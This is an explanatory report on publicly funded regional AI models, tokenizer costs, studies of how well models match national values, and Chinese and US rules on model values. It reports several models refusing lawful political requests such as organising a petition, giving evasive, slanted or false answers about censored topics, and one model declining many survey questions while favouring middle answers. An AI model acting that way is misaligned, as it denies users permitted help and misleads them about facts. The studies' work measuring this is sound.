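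Chile's National Center of Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026. Its supporters include Chile's science ministry, a regional development bank and Amazon's cloud business, according to Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT*. In a first round of training on Amazon's cloud, CENIA adapted the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, using more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. Indigenous languages will come later, AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) reported, so people who write in languages such as Quechua have gained little so far.

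### The shortage of text

All three projects start from the complaint that developers train their models mostly on English. Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the usual training data and Portuguese about 2 per cent, according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. Both figures are far below the share of the world's population that speaks each language.

Those percentages make the problem with Spanish look worse than it is. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 4 per cent is 400 billion, which is more than all the text CENIA collected and plenty for a model to learn to write good Spanish. The training data may still lack text about Latin American subjects, such as Paraguayan labour law or the plot of a Honduran novel. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, complained at the launch that leading models contain much more information about other parts of the world. For Lao or Burmese, by contrast, there may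 be too little text for a model to learn even the language well.

### Why the same sentence costs more in Lao

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each a number. To make a tokenizer, developers typically start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. They find the two units that most often occur side by side in a large sample and make the pair a new token. They repeat this perhaps a hundred thousand times or more, building longer and longer pieces.

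If a tokenizer is trained on a mostly English sample, "hospital" soon becomes a single token. Lao words are too rare in that sample to get many tokens of their own, and each Lao letter takes three bytes to store, so the tokenizer may split a short Lao word into many pieces.

Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepSEA* that a text in Lao needed nearly 7 times as many tokens as its English version with GPT-5's tokenizer, and 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's. Developers usually charge businesses by the token. Suppose a health ministry wants a model to check 1,000 leaflets that would total 500,000 tokens in English. At an illustrative price of US$2 per million tokens, the job would cost US$1 in English, but in Lao it would cost about US$7 with GPT-5's tokenizer or US$2.30 with Gemini's.

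The Lao user also waits longer, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. With a tokenizer like GPT-5's, a model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once can handle a Lao document only about a seventh as long as an English one. People with flat-rate subscriptions don't pay more, though they may reach their usage limits sooner.

The difference between the two tokenizers shows that Lao doesn't have to take this many tokens. Google's developers included more Lao in their vocabulary, and others could too. Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, take about as many tokens as English with every tokenizer that Han and colleagues tested.

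Public developers don't always do better. AI Singapore chose Google's Gemma 2 for an earlier SEA-LION partly because its tokenizer suited the region's languages, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. In version 4.8 it kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Replacing it would have been awkward because a model learns a separate set of numbers for each token and would have had none for the new ones. AI Singapore acknowledges that extra training data can't fully make up for the tokenizer's inefficiency. A team that trains from scratch can avoid this by designing a tokenizer for its own languages.

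### How the models perform

Han and colleagues had five existing tests professionally translated into a total of 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives scores on four of those tests for the eight languages with the least training text: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. Higher scores are better except in the last column, which estimates translation errors.

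| Model | School maths | Science | Reading questions | Translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 95.4 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 3.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |

The commercial models are clearly ahead. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on the maths test in English and less than three points lower in these languages. GPT-5.6 Luna did poorly on the reading questions partly because the test required words copied exactly from a passage, and the model tended to paraphrase.

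The bottom two rows look worse for Singapore, because SEA-LION v4 27B scored almost the same as Gemma 3 27B, the model it was adapted from. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a cheaper way to build a regional model, reports that AI Singapore trained the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 on about 500 billion further tokens in 11 languages. That training made very little difference, at least on these tests.

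This result calls for some caution. Most of the researchers behind the study work at Google, whose model ranked first. They also translated the tests from English, or from Indonesian for science, so the tests measure whether a model can do fairly universal tasks in Khmer, but not whether it knows much about Cambodia.

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui et al., 2026) tests that kind of local knowledge. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the model has to recognise that he has bought a variety of durian, not bedding. The researchers had GPT-5.2 draft questions about eight countries and paid local people to correct them. Few of the 17 models tested scored 80 or higher. Most failures came from missing local knowledge rather than poor reasoning, and models adapted to the region did better.

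This is the best evidence for regional training, though some of the paper's researchers work at AI Singapore and so also have an interest in the result. The researchers also got better answers with prompts that drew attention to culture. This costs developers almost nothing, so a government should try it before paying for more training.

AI Singapore's own tests suggest that adaptation helps most when the original model is weak in a language. On SEA-HELM, its regional benchmark, the larger Nemotron model scored 4.98 in Burmese, on a scale adjusted so that random guessing earns about zero. Adaptation raised the Burmese score to 31.35 and the Tamil score from 21.83 to 56.35. The average over seven languages rose from 49.30 to 63.44. Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well, gained only about two points. SEA-LION v4 probably added little to Gemma for the same reason. Some scores fell,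 including those for recognising unsafe requests in Indonesian and Filipino.

The evidence for Latam-GPT is weaker. Rodrigo Durán, the manager of CENIA, which develops the model, told La Tercera that it was behind on complex reasoning but answered questions about Latin American culture, policy and literature more accurately. Latam-GPT is adapted from Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so it could be much better than the original on Chilean history and still be less accurate than a newer commercial model.

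Another study, *Web search in Latin America* (2026), found a regional gap that training alone may not close. It compared three search engines with four AI assistants on about 1,900 recent events in nine countries. The assistants relied on less local and less varied news than the search engines did. The events were too recent for any of the models to have learnt about them in training, so the assistants depended on the websites they consulted. Latam-GPT would have the same problem if it used the same search tools.

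Most of the evidence from Switzerland comes from companies that have tried Apertus. Artificialy, an AI firm in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino, often prefers it for translating between the country's four national languages, and the canton chose it to translate administrative documents. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for a service that answers residents' questions but has not yet used it for a client, because too many of the model's statements lacked support in the sources. An Artificialy manager estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better but still does worse than other open-weight models at tasks with many steps, such as comparing and booking flights.

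### What each choice does to independence

All three governments can keep using the models they have. Once someone has downloaded a model's parameters, the original developer can't switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, so Latam-GPT is as safe from a shutdown as Apertus.

To get a better model, CENIA depends on Meta or some other company to publish a stronger one it can adapt. If companies stop giving away their best models, Latam-GPT will fall further behind and its developers won't be able to do much about it. The Swiss can train a successor themselves, and are already doing so. Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, will be the largest model their own infrastructure can train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. But they still depend on Nvidia for their supercomputer's chips.

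AI Singapore has adapted Apertus and models from Google, Nvidia and Alibaba, so it can drop any one supplier. Its staff still know how to train a model from scratch, which Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, described to a Taiwanese business magazine as the team's fallback "in the worst case" (何, in *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*). That would be expensive, though, and a model built in a hurry would probably be much worse than the one it replaced.

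Adaptation also limits what outsiders can check. The Swiss developers have published their training data and methods, so a researcher can look up what Apertus learnt from. Durán says that Latam-GPT's openness makes it traceable and so gives it legitimacy with citizens, but people can trace only what CENIA added, because Meta has not published Llama's full training data. Anything odd in Latam-GPT's account of the Falklands War, for example, might have come from Meta's data or from CENIA's.

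Teo told Swissinfo that a truly open-source developer probably can't use certain data, which makes the model less capable. Some of the gap in capability between Apertus and the best commercial models therefore results from rules the Swiss chose to follow.

### Whether the public should pay

The claim from service is that people who speak Burmese need a model that works in Burmese, and if no company will make one, a government should. This claim lapses once somebody else meets the need. On Han and colleagues' tests, commercial models now handle Burmese better than SEA-LION v4 does. A Burmese nurse who can use Gemini gains little from a public alternative that makes more mistakes.

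However, not everyone can use Gemini. Some people can't afford the best models, and some clinics need a model that runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. A 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION is too big for most of these users, and small models are still bad at small languages. Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 93 per cent of the maths problems right in English but only 36 per cent in the eight languages in the table. Public money could help these users most by paying for small models, because companies have less reason to perfect them for poor customers.

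Unusually, most people who would benefit from better Burmese, Khmer or Lao in Singapore's models aren't Singaporeans. Singapore's official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. If the programme is judged by what each person gets, this counts in its favour, because the people with the worst service gain the most, regardless of nationality. Singaporean taxpayers may still ask how they benefit from the spending.

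Teo says that having its own model gives Singapore a choice. Suppliers know that if they charge too much, he told the magazine, "we will say: thank you, goodbye". His team can also tell when a salesman is exaggerating. Both are advantages, but the threat to leave depends mostly on competition between suppliers. A government with good engineers but no model of its own could probably make a credible threat to move from Google to Alibaba.

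Security of supply is a stronger reason, and the shutdown in June made it more persuasive. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, gave it as the reason for Switzerland to build its own AI. A public model can work as insurance even if it is two years behind, as long as it can do the jobs that can't wait. Apertus can translate a residence permit today, but it couldn't yet replace a frontier model that searches a hospital's software for flaws.

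But a government can get most of this protection without training a model. It can download several foreign open-weight models, keep them on its own computers, and employ people who know how to run them. Training a model like Apertus also protects against a future in which nobody publishes good open-weight models. If that happened, a country whose engineers had never trained a model would need years to learn how. Whether the extra protection justifies the cost depends on how likely that future is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

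The need to control data is an even weaker argument for building a national model. Ticino's migration office handles sensitive documents and has good reason not to send them to a company abroad. The canton would have to pay for its own machines, but it could then keep the documents private with any open-weight model, including one from Google or Alibaba.

Public accountability is harder to get from companies that keep their training data secret. If a model helps officials decide who receives a benefit, an applicant's lawyer may want to know what data it was trained on. Apertus, the Swiss model, meets this need much better than the Singaporean and Latin American models. Accountability matters less when a model drafts press releases, so it justifies paying for an open model in a few public services, but not necessarily across the whole civil service.

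Accountability can also conflict with independence from politicians. Durán said he wanted Latam-GPT to be useful "beyond the cycles of government" (El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026)). Universities and companies help run the project, which makes it harder for a new president to turn the model into a mouthpiece, but also harder for voters to end the project if they think it is wasteful.

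### What else the money could buy

S$70 million (about US$55 million) would buy about 227,000 people a year's subscription to a commercial assistant at US$20 a month. Divided among Southeast Asia's 700 million people, it comes to S$0.10 each. Handing out the money would therefore do little for most people, and a project that made everyone's models slightly better could easily be worth more.

Training seems to be a small part of the cost. The first stage of training for the larger SEA-LION v4.8 took 32 Nvidia chips just under eight days, which would cost about US$30,000 at an assumed price of US$5 per chip per hour. Staff, data collection, failed experiments and tests presumably cost far more, and some of that work is useful whichever model people choose.

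SEA-HELM is the best example. Teo says that once a region has a public scoreboard, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba all start to improve their models for it. It's hard to prove that the scoreboard caused the improvement, since these companies also want customers in Indonesia. But a good test costs much less than a good model and doesn't go out of date as quickly. If SEA-HELM did push Google to improve Gemini's Burmese, then Gemini outperforming SEA-LION is partly a success for the programme that built both SEA-LION and the test. Published text collections have the same advantage, since companies can train on them and speakers benefit even if they never hear of the public model.

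The main resource Switzerland gives up for Apertus is computing time. The model uses a considerable share of the public supply, and Oleg Lavrovsky, the head of its user community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that not everyone agrees with this. While part of the supercomputer is being used for Apertus 2.0, climate and drug researchers can't use that part. Comparing the value of Apertus with that of other research would be easier if anyone knew how much people use the model. It has passed four million downloads, but Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside projects that run it and just over 100 adapted versions, including a SEA-LION model.

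The trade-off is sharpest in Chile, which has less money. Nogales (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* that Chile came first in the 2026 edition of a Latin American AI index that CENIA helps to produce, but that it has only 2.1 per cent of the region's graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and that an estimated 13.5 per cent of its companies use AI. More chips would help Chileans run any open-weight model, including Latam-GPT, and the insurance is worth little without them. The science ministry that backed Latam-GPT also led the agreement that Chile signed with OpenAI in November 2026. The ministry could use ChatGPT for office work and Latam-GPT for questions about Chile. But if civil servants use ChatGPT for both, the ministry will find it hard to justify paying for Latam-GPT's next version as a service and will have to justify it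 as insurance.

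## Experiments on how well models fit different countries' values

The public models in Singapore, Switzerland and Latin America are mainly meant to improve language ability and local knowledge. Some governments also want a model with their people's values, and argue that existing models have somebody else's. Researchers can roughly check this claim by giving a model the questionnaires that pollsters give people.

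### How to measure the fit

Most researchers use the World Values Survey, in which representative samples from about 120 countries and territories answer the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Suppose respondents rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ten residents of a small country answer 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the national average is 5. A model answers 8, which is 3 points from that average. The researcher then tells the model which country it is answering for. If it now answers 6, the distance falls to 1, and the researcher reports better "cultural alignment".

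With many questions, researchers either average the distances or reduce the answers to a few scores. The Inglehart–Welzel map combines the answers to ten questions into two scores, one for each axis. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. A model that is 3 units from a country on one axis and 4 on the other is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away.

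The best-known early study used this map. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in September 2024) put the ten questions to five GPT models in English and compared their answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan's (4.10). All five models leaned towards self-expression values.

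The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 per cent of countries. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose to 2.43, so naming the country made Finland's match worse. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* and reported that the findings held. They also used software to search for better-worded instructions, which brought the answers closer to the target country's in most settings.

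What people believe may differ from what they want an assistant to tell them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can study disagreement within countries as well as between them. But the sample averages 20 people per country, and only the British and American samples matched the census, so the ratings can't show what most people in the other countries want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gave people a more controlled choice among four ready-made answers to each of 60 prompts. Most sets of answers differed along the dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

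### Broad values and everyday norms

More recent models place countries fairly well when told which country is meant. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared survey results from 40 countries with the answers of four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its map uses a different scale from Tao's, so their distances aren't comparable. With no country named, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. The models were most accurate about Iran and least accurate about Thailand, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

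The estimates were also out of date. In the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, the models' answers best matched surveys taken an average of 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, depending on the model. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half to two-thirds of the change. Telling the models the year hardly helped. Fine-tuning a model on a national survey would not solve this for long, because the model would keep reflecting the country's values as they were at the time of the survey.

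Models do much worse on everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in ten situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings did.

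The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and real ratings averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar.

When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. Oddly, these default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' own survey answers.

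A model can therefore place Jordan correctly among religious, traditional countries but be unable to tell a guest whether Jordanians mind someone reading a newspaper at dinner. Knowing such social norms is often more useful for everyday advice. Paying for this knowledge is also easier to justify, because a model can have it without holding Jordanian values, and it would help a Swedish visitor too.

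### The language of the prompt

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warned in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can be good at a language without representing its speakers' opinions. Asking in Arabic may therefore not get the answers that Arabs give, and governments may need more than translation. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. They compared four kinds of prompt. One only used the local language. In the others, the user mentioned her country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict a local person's answer.

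The gap between a model's ordinary English answer and the real answers averaged 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

| Model | Local language only | User mentions her country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
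| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language had almost no effect on the fit, and made it slightly worse for three of the models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, where it did no better than role-play, but it removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap. Someone who just writes "I am from Egypt", as a real user might, gets a much smaller improvement.

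No model can close the gap completely, because a country's residents disagree and the model gives only one answer. On a question with ordered answers, this measure amounts to the average distance between the model's answer and each resident's. In the divorce example, a model that answers 5 matches the national average exactly but is still 3.2 points from residents' answers on average.

Eriksson and colleagues got somewhat better results for a sample of 16 societies by prompting in the survey's own language, which raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But a prompt's language doesn't identify the user's country when many countries share that language. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in Arabic or English.

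Models built for one language don't necessarily do better than general-purpose ones. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three small ones, Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi, and none predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. In three Arab countries, asking for a prediction brought GPT-5.4 closer to the real answers by 0.114 but moved Jais further away by 0.022. The version of Jais tested has only 8 billion parameters, so a larger Arabic model might do better. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models too. Its two analyses of one moral questionnaire give conflicting results on whether being made in China reduces the American skew at all.

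The language of a prompt can still change the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When the user had stated her country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice didn't change significantly. The shifts were small, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately.

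The paper's main finding, that the advice was more individualist than local opinion, is unreliable because the paper matches the dilemmas to the wrong survey questions. For example, it uses a question about trust in institutions to measure attitudes to women's careers.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models given the same information in English instead of Chinese judged a friend's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual person could therefore get different health advice by switching languages. A survey of Chinese opinion might show which advice is more typical of China, but it wouldn't show which advice is better for the friend.

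### Differences inside a country

Most of these tests give each country a single position, which hides a lot of disagreement within it. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Schwartz (2014), in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, concluded that values vary much more within countries than between them.

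However, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2021 paper in which Akaliyski and others argue that nations shape values more strongly than demographic groups within them or religions that cross borders. Both views could be right, since nationality might predict a person's values better than any other single trait but still predict them poorly.

Wightman and colleagues then tested ten models on questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries had answered. They gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answers matched that person's. Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, 0.09 apart. On average, Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people comfortable on their income scored 0.04 higher than those who struggled. The differences between countries remained when the researchers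 adjusted for each population's social make-up.

Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education and religion, raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent, which still left more than half unexplained. The scores measure how well people match a model, not how much their values differ, but the results also suggest that a person's country is a weak guide to their opinions. On 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained even less for most models.

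In the divorce example, suppose the government has the model tuned from its original answer of 8 to the national average of 5, an answer nobody in the country gave. The model's distance from the average falls from 3 to 0. But its average distance from the residents falls only from 3.4 to 3.2, and it is now further from the views of the five people who answered 7 or more.

That country is unusually divided. Suppose instead that opinions follow a bell curve in every country, and that 10 per cent of the variance lies between countries. If the overall standard deviation is 1, national averages have a standard deviation of √0.10, or about 0.32, and opinions within a country have one of √0.90, or about 0.95. If a country's average on some question is 0.32 from the world average, the midpoint between the two is 0.16 from the national average, about a sixth of the standard deviation within the country.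 About 43 per cent of citizens are on the world average's side of that midpoint, so tuning a model from the world average to the national one would give them a worse fit on that question.

The national model does better over many questions because its small advantages add up. With ten unrelated values, each differing from the world average by the same amount, about 30 per cent of citizens would still be closer to the world average. That share would also be smaller in a country whose values are far from the model's default, as Jordan's were from GPT-4o's.

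A model adapted to each citizen would fit almost everyone better than the national model if it had their exact views, since hardly anyone is exactly average. In practice it would have to estimate them. If its typical error were half a typical citizen's distance from the national average, and unrelated to that distance, it would fit about 70 per cent of citizens better than the national model on a given question. If the error were as large as that distance, the figure would be 50 per cent.

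Schwartz's account of culture is a better argument for national tuning than the averages are. He treats culture as the norms that underlie a society's institutions, and individuals needn't share those norms. An employee may dislike deference to seniority and still work in an office that expects it. If she follows advice that ignores the expectation, she could miss a promotion, so a model has a good reason to tell her about it. But it can do that without recommending deference or assuming that she approves of it.

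### Questionnaires and conversations

All the survey tests are weakened by the possibility that a model's answers don't match how it behaves in conversation. A model might rate divorce "never justifiable" on a survey, but in a conversation about divorce lay out both sides and ask what the user wants. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to values surveys correlate with how they behave, but that nobody can assume the same of a model.

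The format can also reward models for choosing middle answers. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average match, at 0.75, and tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is never more than 5 points away from anyone, but that answer is little help to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. Claude Opus 4.7 also declined to answer about a fifth of the time. The researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison misses some of the subjects on which people disagree most.

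The surveys are probably also in the models' training data. The World Values Survey has published its questions and results for decades, so a model may be able to repeat Jordan's average without using it when a Jordanian asks for advice. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because it is a less common test. PRISM's live conversations avoid the problem more completely, but they are expensive to collect and include few people per country.

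### Average opinion and right conduct

Even a perfect match with national opinion could be undesirable. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise say that a good score on their test doesn't make a model morally correct.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align models with people's aspirations rather than with what they tolerate. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of Iraqis and Lebanese said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. In a European survey they also cite, 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. A model tuned to such attitudes might advise someone in Beirut on how much to offer an official. People who pay may be adapting sensibly to a corrupt system that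 most of them would like to escape, but advice on paying would help keep that system going.

Their remedy is a fixed minimum standard under which a model should aim to be competent, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Beyond that, it should adapt freely to local conventions and to choices with no right answer, such as how much weight to give family against career.

The survey evidence is weaker than it looks. Europeans who call bribery the easiest route may be complaining about it. A Lebanese respondent who rates bribery 2 on a ten-point scale hasn't said "never", but she isn't recommending it either. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, though, since most people know of a common practice in their own country that they wouldn't want an AI model to encourage.

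A harder question is who decides what a society aspires to. An elected government could say that this is its job, and that it wanted a national model in order to avoid a floor written by foreign researchers or companies. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a model trained on "human preferences" in practice reflects whichever people a company happened to sample. They also argue that their floor doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because accuracy depends on facts and competence depends on results.

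A government could reasonably respond to Kazeev and Phan by asking for a model that follows its laws and constitution rather than its survey averages. A country's laws are often better evidence of its aspirations than its opinion polls are. For example, bribing an official is usually a crime even where many people tolerate it. Such a model would achieve most of what Kazeev and Phan want without the government giving up the choice to outsiders.

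Neither proposal deals well with unjust laws. Kazeev and Phan want models to reject the view that same-sex attraction is an illness, for example, and they note that sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries. A model in one of those countries could get every medical fact right, stay within the law, and still advise a father to throw his gay son out of the house. The floor would not clearly forbid that advice. To rule it out, the model would need a further principle about how people may treat one another, which some writers on alignment draw from human rights. A government that has signed a human-rights treaty can't easily dismiss such a principle as a foreign imposition, although it may deny that the treaty protects the son.

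## Chinese and US rules on the values a model may express

A government that wants AI models to express certain values can make rules for the companies that build them instead of commissioning its own models. China adopted such rules in 2023 for chatbots that serve its public. In 2025 the United States adopted a much narrower rule, which covers only the models its federal agencies buy.

### China's measures and tests

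China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, as well as obscenity and false information. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex and several other characteristics, which many democracies require too.

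A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and register with the authorities. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Regulators can suspend a provider that refuses to correct a violation, and have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules. The measures don't apply to businesses and universities that build or use models without offering them to the public.

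A duty to uphold socialist values is hard to test as it stands. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, makes it more specific by listing 31 risks in a model's training data and answers. Eight are violations of socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of privacy and copyright. An assessor tests the model with questions drawn from three question banks.

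| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum number used in the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The questions the model should answer must cover subjects including China's system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. If asked how China chooses its leaders, for example, the model may lose marks for refusing or for giving an answer that harms the national image. The developer's safest course is therefore to train it to give the official account.

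The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it exists partly to support registration, so developers have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Its American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

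### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned people or events that Chinese censors had suppressed online. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

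The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology probably doesn't explain it. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and it was the only one released before the 2023 measures. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. Most of the models in the study date from 2023.

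A newer experiment controls for a model's general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests the models refused.

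| Developers' country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| United States (four models) | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The American models were also more reluctant to help with requests about China, perhaps because organising a petition there could put the user in danger. A similar concern might explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, though the difference between their first two columns is almost three times as large as the American models'.

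The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to criticise the government. Across all three settings, they refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42 per cent of requests to express opposition without organising anyone. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about complaints.

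When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models gave evasive answers more often. These made up 23 per cent of their political replies in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting refusals can therefore miss many evasive answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, likewise found few outright refusals but many answers that left out sensitive material or put an official slant on it.

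Refusals can also make a censored model look safe. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda, so a model that avoids politics altogether scores well. To separate caution from censorship, it also tests models on 50 factual claims critical of China, for instance that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political claims, but censorship explained part of the results for models from two Chinese laboratories.

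Western models also withhold some political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or selective omissions across all three groups, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, they couldn't show that Chinese models as a group were especially reluctant about politics, because the estimate depended heavily on which American models they included. The evidence that Chinese models treat China differently is much stronger than the evidence that they avoid politics in general.

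### Whether the restrictions leave China

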